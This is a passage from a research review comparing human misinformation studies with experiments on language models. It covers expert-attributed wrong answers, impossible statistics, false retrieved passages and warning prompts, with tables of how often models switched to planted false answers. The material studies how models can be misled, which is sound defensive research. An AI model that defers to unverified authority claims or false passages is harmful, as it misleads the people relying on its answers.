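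Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested four larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer releases have superseded. They used 5,000 questions in English and four Indian languages. For each question, they picked one wrong option and attributed it to different sources, with a sentence such as "A subject expert chose option X". The table shows how often, in percent, each model switched to that option on questions it had answered correctly without a hint.

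| Who chose the wrong option | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subject expert | 37.0 | 17.0 | 66.0 | 37.0 |
| Most people who saw the question | 12.9 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| A student, who "guessed" it | 5.4 | 7.4 | 14.5 | 34.7 |
| Another AI assistant | 1.3 | 7.0 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| A source that is correct 90% of the time | 20.3 | 9.6 | 58.6 | 25.9 |
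| A source that is correct 50% of the time | 2.1 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 28.2 |
| A source that is correct 20% of the time | 2.6 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 27.3 |

The expert was also the most influential source for every one of these models, as it should be. But the models differed in how well they distinguished a source that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 20% of the time. Gemma 4 31B and Claude did so clearly, GPT-5.4 barely did, and Qwen3-32B did not. Size alone cannot explain these differences, because Gemma and Qwen are about the same size.

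Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure how often a model would have switched to the same wrong option by chance, so chance alone may explain the smallest rates. They also turned off extended reasoning where they could. A source that is right 20% of the time is not necessarily worse than guessing, since questions in MMLU-Pro, the English test they used, can have up to ten options.

A low switching rate can also reflect poor judgement. Suppose a question has ten options and a source with 90% accuracy names option X, choosing at random among the wrong options when it errs. By Bayes' rule, this makes X 81 times as likely as before relative to every other option. A model that gave its own answer a 60% chance and X a 4% chance should then switch to X. GPT-5.4 got only 46% of the questions right without a hint, so many of its answers warranted low confidence, yet it switched in under 10% of cases.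 It may well have switched too rarely, just as Qwen3-32B followed the 20% source too often.

Following an expert also helps when the expert is right. Pooled over the four models, accuracy was 49.9% with an irrelevant sentence in the prompt, 84.9% when an expert endorsed the right answer and 30.0% when an expert endorsed a wrong one. At these rates, expert endorsements would raise overall accuracy if they were correct more than 36% of the time, assuming the expert's errors were not concentrated in particular kinds of question. Most real experts should manage that in their own subject. But anyone can write "a subject expert" in a prompt, and the models had no way to check it.

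### Evidence that only looks rigorous

A source can also seem credible because of how it presents its evidence. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this in six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model read an invented workplace discussion in which four sources estimated a figure, such as a company's customer retention. The model then gave its own estimate. In the main comparison, one source disagreed with the rest. It gave either a number alone or a number with a description of its method, sometimes with statistics that were either valid or impossible.

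One of the impossible statistics was a 95% confidence interval (the range that should contain the true figure) only 0.06 percentage points wide. With a sample of 2,400 and a retention rate of 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide. The researchers measured the dissenter's influence on a scale from 0, where the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources, to 1, where it matched the dissenter's figure. If the other sources average 82%, the dissenter gives 49% and the model estimates 60%, the dissenter's influence is 22/33, or 0.67.

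The dissenter influenced the models nearly as much with impossible statistics as with valid ones (0.67 versus 0.68 on Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.48 versus 0.58 on GPT-5.4). When the researchers showed Opus the claim about retention on its own and asked for a statistical review, it identified the impossible interval every time. It had the knowledge to reject the claim but did not use it when weighing several sources. This explanation does not cover every case, because none of the models reliably spotted the impossible statistic in the marketing scenario, even when they saw it alone.

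A method described in jargon from the wrong field influenced the models hardly more than a bare number did. The models could distinguish an appropriate method from an inappropriate one, but they gave too much weight to precise figures that the method could not have produced.

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of errors to look for, and concluded that it reduced the influence of good and bad statistics alike. In two of the models, however, it reduced the influence of impossible statistics more than that of valid ones, by 0.22 versus 0.04 in GPT-5.4 and by 0.39 versus 0.18 in Opus. In Qwen 32B, it increased the influence of both. A user would also have to know which errors to expect before writing such a checklist.

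## Does a warning protect the original answer?

A witness who knows who wrote an account still has to decide how far to trust it. A warning is a statement that the account is or may be wrong, given either before the witness meets the misleading details (a pre-warning) or afterwards (a post-warning). A pre-warning may change how people read the account, but a post-warning given just before the test can change only how they answer, because they have already taken in the false details.

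### Early and late warnings

Greene, Flynn and Loftus compared warnings given before and after a misleading report in 1982. People saw pictures of a burglary, read a report with false details, and then took a memory test. The researchers told some of them that the police cadet who wrote the report was inexperienced and might have made mistakes. According to Blank and Launay, the warning reduced the misinformation effect only when people heard it before reading the report, and even then it didn't eliminate the effect.

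People who heard the warning first also took longer to read the report. *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* (Karanian, Thomas and Race, 2024) describes two ways an early warning might work. Warned people may note more carefully where each detail comes from, especially when it conflicts with what they saw, and so find it easier to separate the report from the event later. Or they may pay less attention to a report they distrust and remember less of it. The longer reading times favour the first explanation. They also fit the finding of Tousignant, Hall and Loftus that slow readers noticed more discrepancies and resisted misinformation better.

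Post-warnings have looked more effective in later work. In an experiment that Karanian and colleagues reported in 2020, 65 adults watched 22 minutes of the silent heist film *Rififi* and answered questions about it. They then listened, in a brain scanner, to a narrative that misdescribed eight of 24 critical details. One group heard beforehand that the researchers could not verify the narrative, another received a warning afterwards, and a third received none. Both warned groups chose fewer of the false details on the final test than the unwarned group.

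The reason may be that warned people drew more on the film and less on the narrative. Consistent with this, their scans during the final test showed more activity in visual areas and less in auditory ones. But with only 21 or 22 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether an early warning works moderately better than a late one. Everyone had also answered the same questions once before hearing the narrative, which can change how suggestible people are.

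### How much a late warning recovers

Blank and Launay's meta-analysis covers 25 papers in which people received a single warning immediately before the memory test. They left out pre-warnings partly because police can caution a witness at the start of an interview but rarely know in advance that someone is about to mislead the witness. Some papers reported the same experiment with and without a warning, which gave 19 direct comparisons for memory of the original detail and 43 for endorsement of the false one. The table gives the average odds ratios.

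| Measure | Odds ratio, no warning | Odds ratio, warning | Effect remaining, by odds ratios | Effect remaining, by log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the original detail | 3.40 | 1.47 | 43% | 31% |
| Endorsement of the false detail | 4.84 | 2.10 | 43% | 47% |

Blank and Launay report that warnings cut the effects on original details and on endorsement to 43% of their original size, which they calculated by dividing the odds ratio with a warning by the odds ratio without one. This calculation can never give zero. If a warning completely removed the effect on original details, the odds ratio would be 1, and the result would still be 1/3.40, or 29%. Proportions make more sense on the log-odds scale, where no effect is 0. On that scale, the effect on original details fell from 1.22 to 0.39, leaving 31% of it, and the effect on endorsement fell from 1.58 to 0.74, leaving 47%. The exact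 match at 43% is therefore a product of the odds-ratio scale. Blank and Launay also give differences in percentage points for a smaller set of comparisons, in which 35% and 37% of the effects remained.

These figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.47 runs from 1.06 to 2.05, so even if the unwarned figure were exact, between 5% and 59% of the effect on original details could remain after a warning. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they rest on the assumption that the true effect was the same in every study, although results ranged from no benefit to complete protection. It is safe to conclude that a late warning removes a large part of the effect on average, but not that it protects memory for the original better than it prevents endorsement of the false detail.

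A warning could also shrink the misinformation effect by making people doubt things they remember correctly. Blank and Launay checked this with 16 comparisons. Without a warning, people were right about 51.5% of misdescribed details and 74.7% of control details. With a warning, they were right about 63.3% and 71.4%. The gap shrank by 15.1 percentage points, of which 11.8 came from better answers about misdescribed details and 3.3 from worse answers about control details.

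Blank and Launay call this harmful effect negligible because it was not statistically significant. I am a little more cautious because, at face value, it accounts for about a fifth of the apparent improvement. In separate work, Echterhoff and colleagues had found a similar effect, in which people who had been warned rejected some details that the account had reported correctly. They called this the tainted truth effect.

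### Vague warnings, specific warnings and explanations

The cadet's inexperience meant only that the account might contain errors. Other researchers have told people that the account definitely contained errors, that nothing in it was a correct answer to any test question, or exactly which detail was false. Wright did the last of these in a 1993 experiment, telling people that the woman in the slides had not eaten cereal with her breakfast, and the misinformation effect almost disappeared.

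In Blank and Launay's meta-analysis, warnings that mentioned only the possibility of errors did not do significantly worse than more specific ones, though one would expect them to. They did somewhat worse when the analysis excluded unusual results, but the differences were still not significant. Discrediting the source after the event worked about as well as other warnings.

The only feature that made a clear difference was an explanation of the deception. In three of the papers, the researchers told participants before the test, much as they would in a debriefing, that the account contained false details, why they had put them there, and what the experiment was meant to show. No significant misinformation effect remained in these studies. Blank and Launay call this procedure enlightenment and suggest that it changes how people understand the task. People who know about the deception look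 for two conflicting answers and ask where each came from, whereas people who trust the account look for one answer and accept whatever comes to mind. An explanation may also make people keen to show that they can resist the false details.

This result rests on 12 effect sizes from three papers, two of them by Blank or a group that included him. It was only marginally significant in a more conservative version of the analysis. Blank and Launay also compared kinds of warning by the misinformation effect that remained after each, without subtracting the effect each study would have had with no warning. The studies that explained the deception may just have had weaker effects to begin with.

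*Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence*, by Higham, Blank and Luna, gives better evidence about specificity because it directly compares a general warning with a specific one. In the experiment, 48 students saw 15 slides of a staged murder, each followed by a written description with one false detail. Before the test, all the students read that the descriptions had contained inaccuracies. For half of them, the 15 questions about misdescribed details were also printed in red and the 15 control questions in green. Students who had only the general warning still did significantly worse on the misdescribed details than on the controls, but there was no such difference among those who also saw the colours.

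The colours might have allowed students to answer by elimination. If a red question offered "bungalow" and "two-storey house", a student who remembered reading "bungalow" could choose the other option without remembering the slide. But Higham and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment, where students had to recall the detail themselves.

When students who received only the general warning had not noticed a discrepancy between slide and description, they chose the original detail less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. When they had noticed one, they were nearly always right. People who get a general warning know that there are errors somewhere, but if they remember only one version of a detail, they have little reason to suspect it. Stronger memories explain part of the difference, since students noticed discrepancies more often for details that were easier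 to remember anyway.

Blank and Launay point out that specific warnings are rarely possible outside a laboratory. An interviewer who knows which details are false has little need to warn the witness about them. A vague warning is more realistic, and Smołka and Rubínová (2026) tested one under difficult conditions in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*. They asked people to imagine being an undercover agent and showed them four videos of similar surveillance missions. Participants then watched another agent's account of the first mission, which included false details. Some of these were entirely new, and others came from one of the other three missions. Before the test, half the participants read that people's reports can contain mistakes and that they should rely on their own memory of the first mission.

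The warning did not increase the number of correct answers on any of three tests. It reduced endorsement of false details only on the multiple-choice test, and only for new details. Among the 298 people analysed, those without a warning chose the new false detail in about 25% of cases, and those with a warning did so in about 16%. For details borrowed from another mission, the figures were 17% and 16%. This makes sense if warnings prompt people to ask whether they saw a detail or only heard about it, because they had seen the borrowed details, but in a different video.

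The lack of an effect in free recall is weak evidence about whether warnings work, because people hardly ever mentioned the false details there even without a warning. Blank and Launay also found that more endorsement of false details remained after warnings in recall tests than in recognition tests. Smołka and Rubínová suggest that the wording of their warning may have been too general, and Higham and colleagues' result supports this.

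### Where a warning stands in a prompt

A language model has no delay between reading and remembering, but a warning in its prompt can still come before or after the misleading passage. The model processes each word using only earlier words as context, so a warning before the passage can affect how it processes every word of the passage. A warning after the passage can affect only what the model does next, including how much it takes from the passage when it answers. This is quite close to the difference between warning a witness before the misleading account and warning them after it but before the memory test.

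Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, tested an early warning in six models that newer ones have since replaced. They used multiple-choice questions, each with a paragraph arguing for one wrong option. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly without the paragraph, so their susceptibility rate is a context-following rate.

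They first varied where the paragraph appeared. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as coming from the user or the assistant (the model). They put the paragraph in the same user turn as the question, in a separate user turn, or in an assistant turn, as though the model had supplied it. The table shows how often each model chose the false answer, averaged over three sets of questions.

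| Model | Same user turn as the question | Separate assistant turn | Separate user turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 45% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 62% | 46% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 74% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 74% | 77% |

Five of the six models followed the false paragraph more often when it came from the user than when it came from the assistant. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, seems to be responsible. Han and colleagues also tested the four open models in their base versions, before this training. All four followed the assistant's paragraph most often, at 62% to 66% on average, compared with 50% to 56% for a separate user turn. Instruction tuning reversed this order in every model except Qwen. The gap between user and assistant usually narrowed as the false paragraph grew longer.

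Han and colleagues then added a warning to the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the conversation. It told the model to use its own knowledge if the document seemed to contain incorrect information. On questions from Google searches, the average rate of false answers fell by 69.1% in GPT-4o (from about 44% to 14%) and by 20.1% in GPT-4o mini (from about 75% to 60%), but hardly changed in the four open models. The paper gives these falls as percentage points, but they must be relative changes, because GPT-4o's average was only about 44% without the warning.

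In log-odds, these are shifts of roughly 1.6 and 0.7. The warnings in Blank and Launay's meta-analysis cut endorsement of false details from 42.3% to 28.5%, a shift of 0.6. GPT-4o mini therefore responded to warnings about as much as the average human participant, GPT-4o responded much more, and the open models barely responded. The comparison is rough, because the models had shown that they knew the answers, while many of the people may never have noticed the original detail, in which case a warning could not help them recall it.

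Han and colleagues suggest that the two OpenAI models follow system prompts more strictly. That would explain the result without any improvement in how well the models detect errors. The original system prompt told the models to answer "based on the document", so a model that gave the false answer was following instructions, and the warning allowed it to answer differently. Because every document in the experiment was false, the results do not show whether the warned models would also have ignored true ones.

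### Doubting the passage or changing the instructions

A warning often tells a model both that the passage may be wrong and which source to follow if the passage conflicts with the model's own answer. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) shows that the instruction about which source to follow can matter more. Lai and Huang wrote three passages for each of 3,629 questions about news events: one supported the true answer, one supported a false answer, and one did not settle the question.

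The baseline prompt told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed correct if the two conflicted. A second prompt, called Verify, told them to check the passage's reliability, then either answer from it or decline to answer. The table shows results, as percentages of questions, for events that took place before the models' training data ended.

| Model | False answer adopted, baseline | False answer adopted, Verify | Correct with true passage, baseline | Correct with true passage, Verify |
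|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |

The Verify prompt, which asked for a check, made every model worse with both true and false passages. One question asked which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in April 2021. The answer was the America First Caucus, but the false passage called it the Freedom First Caucus. With the baseline prompt, o4-mini answered correctly with either passage. With Verify, it gave the false name after reading the false passage and declined to answer after reading the true one. False answers rose more on questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage. For o4-mini, the rise was 60 points on those questions and 41 on the rest.

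The harm probably came from the rule that the passage takes priority, not from the check. Lai and Huang separated the two parts of the instruction on 902 questions about later events. Telling models to put the passage first, without asking for a check, increased false answers compared with the baseline. Adding the check lowered the rate in all five models tested, offsetting some of the increase. But models seldom had a stored answer about these events, so the comparison mostly tests whether a check makes them reluctant to accept a false passage, rather than whether it protects what they know.

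A third prompt warned that passages might be misleading and told the models to prioritise their own knowledge. On the older events, it restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point. The warning itself may not have caused this recovery. The models had already given these answers under the baseline prompt, which contained no warning, so removing the rule that favoured the passage could have restored them. Isolating the warning's effect would require keeping the priority rule fixed and adding or removing only the statement that the passage may be false.

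Warnings given to people also include an instruction about which source to use. Karanian and colleagues told people to base their answers only on the film, and Smołka and Rubínová told them to rely on their memory of the first mission. That instruction probably matters less for people, because a witness's task is always to report the event. A model's task can be to report what a document says, to say what is true, or some mixture, and the warning can change which of these it attempts.

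### One sceptical sentence

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a warning with true passages as well as false ones. They had three agents, all copies of the same model, discuss a question and then either vote or adopt the last speaker's answer. Some or all of the agents had read a short false statement that pointed to the wrong answer. The questions covered common sense, moral judgement and facts that take several steps to work out. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

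The warning was one sentence added to every agent's instructions, telling agents that any extra information might be unreliable and that they should check it against their own knowledge and the task before relying on it. When all three agents had read the false statement, the warning clearly raised accuracy in eight of the nine model-task combinations. The largest gains were 18 points when the final answer was decided by vote and 28 points when it was the last speaker's answer. False statements had lowered accuracy in these debates by 14 to 47 points, so the warning recovered only part of the loss. When only one agent had read the false statement, the warning helped less often, because the other two could usually outvote that agent.

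With voting, when the model saw a true statement or no statement, the warning sentence's effect ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3, and none of these changes was significant. Becker and colleagues conclude that developers can add such a sentence without knowing whether the context is reliable. Any loss is probably small, but the tests used only 98 to 148 questions for each task, too few to rule out a loss of several points. Blank and Launay's estimate of the loss in people, 3.3 points, is uncertain for much the same reason.

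The same study tried a later and more detailed warning. After the discussion, a separate verifier agent listed every claim that the task did not support and labeled each one plausible or doubtful. The other agents read this list before giving their final answers. The list changed between 2% and 25% of the answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on the moral questions by 7 or 8 points for two of the models.

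Becker and colleagues attribute this failure to timing, since the verifier intervened only after the agents had stated their solutions. That is plausible, but the verifier differed from the sceptical sentence in other ways. It had to judge claims itself and could be wrong, and it was instructed to list true background facts along with false ones. It was also tested only with one misinformed agent out of three, a setting in which the sceptical sentence had little to correct too. The sentence was hardly a pure pre-warning, because it appeared in the instructions before the false statement and again when the agents wrote their final answers and voted.

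None of these experiments compares the same warning before and after the passage. The web-page warning in Guo and colleagues' hint experiments removed about half of a hint's influence, but it also came first. It is therefore unclear whether models show the pattern Greene, Flynn and Loftus found in people, where only an early warning helped. A simple test would be to give one model the same question, passage and warning, with the warning either before or after the passage, and measure how much the log-odds of the stored answer change.

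Warnings that point to particular errors have had little more success in small models. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on medical evidence that conflicted with established knowledge. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged implausible or dangerous evidence, and its flags appeared next to the evidence in the prompt. The two smaller models mentioned the problem more often in their written reasoning and were slightly more uncertain, but still tended to accept the evidence and follow its logic. By contrast, flagging a specific problem was enough to make Higham and colleagues' students search for another answer.

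Model size may matter. The open models that Han and colleagues tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters and barely responded to a general warning, while the models in the debates were mostly larger. But the materials and instructions also differed. Newer models have superseded the strongest ones in these studies, so the results are a poor guide to how much a warning would help today's best models.

### When the text is usually true

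Whether a warning is worth giving depends on how often the text is wrong. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, describe any fixed way of treating context with a simple formula:

S(π) = π·S(1) + (1 − π)·S(0)

Here π is the share of contexts that are right, S(1) is the average score when the context is right, and S(0) is the average score when it is wrong. A model with a standing warning and the same model without one each follow a fixed rule, so the average score of each is a straight line in π, and which one scores higher depends on where π falls relative to the point where the lines cross. If a warning raises the score by b points when the context is wrong and lowers it by c points when the context is right, it raises the overall average when the share of wrong contexts is greater than c/(b + c).

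The human averages can go into the same formula. Warnings raised accuracy by 11.8 points on misdescribed details and lowered it by 3.3 on the rest, so they improve accuracy overall if more than 3.3/15.1, or 22%, of the details in question are false. Laboratory studies can easily exceed that share, and Higham and colleagues misdescribed half of the details they tested. In an ordinary witness's account of a crash, the share of false details may well be below 22%. That threshold is at best a rough guide because the 3.3-point loss is uncertain, but a loss of about three points can matter when most of the information is correct.

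For models, the share of passages that must be false before a warning helps overall depends heavily on the warning's wording. GPT-5.1 did worse with the Verify prompt than with the baseline on both false and true passages, so that prompt would not help at any mix of the two. A warning that raised accuracy by 10 points on false passages and lowered it by 2 on true ones would help overall if more than one passage in six were false. If the sceptical sentence in the debates really does no harm when the context is true, it is worth adding even when errors are rare.

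A system that adjusted its trust to the actual error rate could do better than either fixed rule. Pham Van and Tran show that a system that knows π can always score at least as well as any fixed rule. A warning might therefore help more if it stated the error rate, for example that about 10% of the documents in a collection are wrong. But when Guo and colleagues told two small models how accurate a source was, the models adjusted far too little, so stating the error rate may not be enough.

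None of these model experiments includes the warning that works best on people, an explanation of the deception. They also don't compare vague and specific warnings on the same questions, and their materials would make such a comparison difficult. A typical prompt contains one passage and asks about the one false claim in it. Telling the model that the passage contains an error comes close to telling it which answer is wrong, so a general warning, a specific one and a full explanation would convey much the same information. A better test would use a longer document with, say, ten facts, three of them false, and ask the model about all ten. One version of the prompt would say that the document contained errors, another would mark the three questions affected, and a third would explain who had inserted the errors and why. The model's answers about the seven true facts would show how often each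 warning made it reject accurate information.

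## Does confidence in the original answer protect it?

A warning is of little use to someone who has no other answer to return to. A witness or a model seems likely to hold on to an original answer better if it is confident, but "confident" can mean several things. A memory is strong if it comes back easily and reliably. Stated confidence is how sure people say they are, and accuracy is whether they are right. These usually go together, but a witness can be certain of the wrong sign, or pick the right one while believing it to be a guess. Repetition can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. According to *The illusory certainty*, experiments show that people are more confident after judging a statement they have seen before, whether or not it is true.

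### Sure witnesses and unsure witnesses

Strong memories seem to resist misleading information better. In the 1978 experiments, the misleading question did more harm once memory of the slides had faded. It is harder to tell whether feeling sure has a separate effect, because people who feel sure often remember better too.

Studies of pairs of witnesses come closer to an answer. Wright and colleagues showed pairs of people slightly different photographs of a crime, so that one person in each pair saw an accomplice and the other did not. Questioned separately straight afterwards, 98% correctly reported what they had seen. Each pair then discussed the crime, and about three-quarters settled on one version. Since nearly everyone had started out right, agreement usually meant that one person had given up a correct answer, and in almost every case that was the less confident of the two.

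Accuracy can't explain who gave way, because almost everyone was accurate. But the result doesn't show that confidence alone protected the other person, since the more confident member of a pair may also have had a stronger memory or argued more forcefully. Speaking order also mattered in another study of such conversations, where the person who first mentioned a detail was less likely to adopt their partner's version than the person who spoke second.

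How well people think they remember something also affects how much others influence them. People who thought they had seen a scene for less time than their partner were much more likely to adopt the partner's account than people who thought they had seen it for longer. In groups, false reports from people working for the experimenter had more influence on participants who were unsure of their own memories. People seem to compare how well they think they remember with how well they think the other person does, so their confidence is partly a judgement about the source.

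### Errors about familiar facts

For a model's stored facts, the closer human match is general knowledge, which people have usually met many times without remembering where.

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories containing both correct and incorrect information about the real world, then answered general knowledge questions after a short delay. People were more likely to give an answer, right or wrong, if a story had contained it. This happened with better-known facts as well as obscure ones, and reading the stories repeatedly made the effect larger. A week later, the effect was strongest for facts that had also come up in the first test.

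The participants knew they were using the stories, but reading a claim in a story still made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment. This included false claims that people who had not read the stories rarely produced. People's confidence after reading misinformation can therefore be a poor estimate of their confidence beforehand. With a model, researchers can avoid this problem by measuring confidence in the closed-book answer before adding the context.

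In the first experiment in *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) warned students that the stories contained errors, but this did not reduce the students' reliance on them. In the second, they warned everyone and gave some people stories written for 12-year-olds, which should have left more attention free for spotting errors. The easier stories did not help either. Reliance on the errors fell only in the third experiment, where readers pressed a key each time they noticed an error, and it did not disappear. Warnings reduce the misinformation effect in witnesses by more than half on average, so methods that protect memory for an event may not protect general knowledge as well.

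Repetition alone can also work against knowledge. In experiments on the illusory truth effect, people first read some statements, often while rating how interesting they are. Later they judge a mixture of old and new statements as true or false, and they call the old ones true more often. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*.

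Udry and Barber (2024), in their review *The illusory truth effect*, conclude that repetition increases belief even in claims that are implausible or contradict prior knowledge. Psychologists had long assumed that the effect needs uncertainty, so that no amount of repetition would persuade someone that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this with statements, half of which concerned facts that people generally know, and found that repetition raised belief in both halves. Later experiments found the same in children and with facts that almost everyone knows.

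### Does knowledge or familiarity come first?

Fazio and colleagues also compared two accounts of how people make these judgements. In one, people search their memory first and rely on fluency, the ease with which a statement comes to mind, only if the search fails. In the other, a fluent statement seems true and people don't consult what they know. Suppose someone retrieves the relevant knowledge with probability K, relies on fluency with probability F, and otherwise guesses "true" with probability G. The probability of calling a false statement true is then:

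Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

The two accounts' predictions differ most for well-known facts. Suppose people have a 90% chance of knowing the relevant fact (K = 0.9) and a 50% chance of answering "true" when they guess (G = 0.5), and that repetition raises their chance of relying on fluency (F) from 0.1 to 0.2. If they use knowledge first, the share of false statements they judge true rises from 5.5% to 6.0%. If they use fluency first, it rises from 14.5% to 24%.

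The fluency-first account fitted the 2015 data better, but this conclusion now looks doubtful. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) points out that the original knowledge-first model had more parameters than the data could determine. The model also assumed that people retrieve their knowledge as easily for false statements as for true ones, though a false statement is probably a worse reminder of the fact that disproves it. With both problems corrected, the two accounts fitted seven earlier data sets about equally well. Schmidt and Heck (2024) also stress how much the comparison depends on such assumptions.

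*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* then describes two new experiments. In the first, 198 people rated 60 statements for interest and then judged the truth of 120, half of them new. Repetition raised "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible false ones and 0.17 for implausible false ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the fluency-first model did not. In the second, 126 students saw a cue before each statement. One helpful cue, shown before a statement about gliders, was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Helpful cues made judgements much more accurate but left the effect of repetition about the same size. The knowledge-first model again fitted the results better than the fluency-first model, but its fit was poor.

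Knowledge therefore seems to limit the effect without removing it. How much it does so is uncertain, because people rarely call an implausible statement true, and when that rate is near 0%, an influence of a given strength changes it only slightly.

### The same push from different starting points

The same problem arises with models, and log-odds make it easier to see. Suppose a model is choosing between its stored answer and a suggested one, and a passage adds 2 to the log-odds of the suggested answer, which multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.39. If the suggested answer starts at 10%, its odds are 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. The passage raises them to 0.821, which is a probability of 45%. If it starts at 30%, the odds rise from 0.429 to 3.17, or 76%.

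| Suggested answer before the passage | After a shift of +2 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6 |
| 10% | 45% | 35 |
| 30% | 76% | 46 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |

A model that always gives its more probable answer would keep the stored one in the 10% case and switch in the 30% case. A confident model can therefore keep its answer even when the suggestion influences it as strongly as an unsure one, because the suggested answer started further behind.

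Confidence would protect an answer more strongly if it also made the shift towards the suggested answer smaller. A shift of +1, for instance, would raise the suggested answer from 10% to only 23%. If the shift is +2 whatever the starting point, one passage would raise it from 10% to 45% and a second with the same effect would raise it to 86%, so a model that had seemed resistant would switch. Guo and colleagues found that suggestions shifted small models by roughly the same amount whether the suggested option started out likely or unlikely, which favours the weaker kind of protection. Most experiments report only which answer a model gave, so their results are usually compatible with either kind.

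### ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran an early, large test of whether the probability a model gives its original answer predicts whether it will keep that answer after reading a conflicting document. They had GPT-4o write just under 1,300 questions from web pages on six subjects: drug dosages, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. One question was about the maximum daily dose of extended-release oxybutynin for adults with an overactive bladder. Each model answered first without a document and then with one.

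The researchers altered the answer in the document by varying amounts. They multiplied doses, records and figures in news stories by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved dates by up to 100 years in steps of 20. They made three altered versions of each name and place, one slight, one significant and one comical. Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface, and Miami became Fort Lauderdale, Marisole or Miameme.

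The table shows results, in percent, for cases where either the closed-book answer or the document was right, but not both. The remaining replies matched neither. Newer models have since replaced all six.

| Model | Stored answer right: kept it | Stored answer right: followed the document | Stored answer wrong: kept it | Stored answer wrong: followed the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 4.2 | 90.1 |
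| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 5.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 7.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 4.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 5.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 4.1 | 79.3 |

Every model followed the document much more often when it was right. A model has no separate access to the truth, so the difference may arise because it was more confident in its correct answers or because the altered values looked wrong. Resistance to false values also depended on more than how much a model knew. Claude Opus and GPT-4o answered almost the same share of questions correctly without a document (46.3% and 46.7%), yet GPT-4o adopted false values about twice as often.

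Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the closed-book answer, which was available for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3. They sorted the answers into ten probability bands and calculated how often the model followed the document in each. The rate fell as confidence rose in all six subjects. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so each 10-point rise in probability lowered the rate by 1 to 4.5 points. Confidence mattered more for dates than for news, and more when the prompt told the model to use its judgement than when it gave a strict instruction to follow the document.

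These slopes do not show that confidence weakened the document's push. Suppose the model chooses only between its stored answer and the document's, and every document adds 3 to the log-odds of its own answer. The model would then give the document's answer 99% of the time if the stored answer started with a probability of 10%, and 69% of the time if it started at 90%. Even with a constant push, that is a fall of about 3.8 points for every 10 points of confidence, well within the range that Wu and colleagues found. Real cases are messier because an altered value usually competes with many other wrong answers.

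The models also adopted false values less often when the alterations were more extreme. Loftus's witnesses similarly rejected blatant errors, but the models' behavior too could result from how probable they found each value before reading the document. A model that is fairly sure of a 30 mg dose might give 36 mg a small probability and 300 mg almost none, so a document with the same influence could lead it to adopt 36 mg but not 300 mg. At the same distance from the original value, Claude Opus adopted false values about 30% less often than GPT-4o.

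### When a model is confident and wrong

High confidence in the original answer is a useful defence only if confident answers tend to be correct. In ClashEval, Llama-3's closed-book answers had an average probability of 0.73, but only 22.8% were correct. GPT-4o was less confident on average (0.68) and right about twice as often. Comparing GPT-4o's confidence across subjects was also misleading. Its answers about names had an average probability of 0.85 and were right 44.5% of the time, while its answers about Olympic records had an average probability of 0.50 and were right 62.8% of the time.

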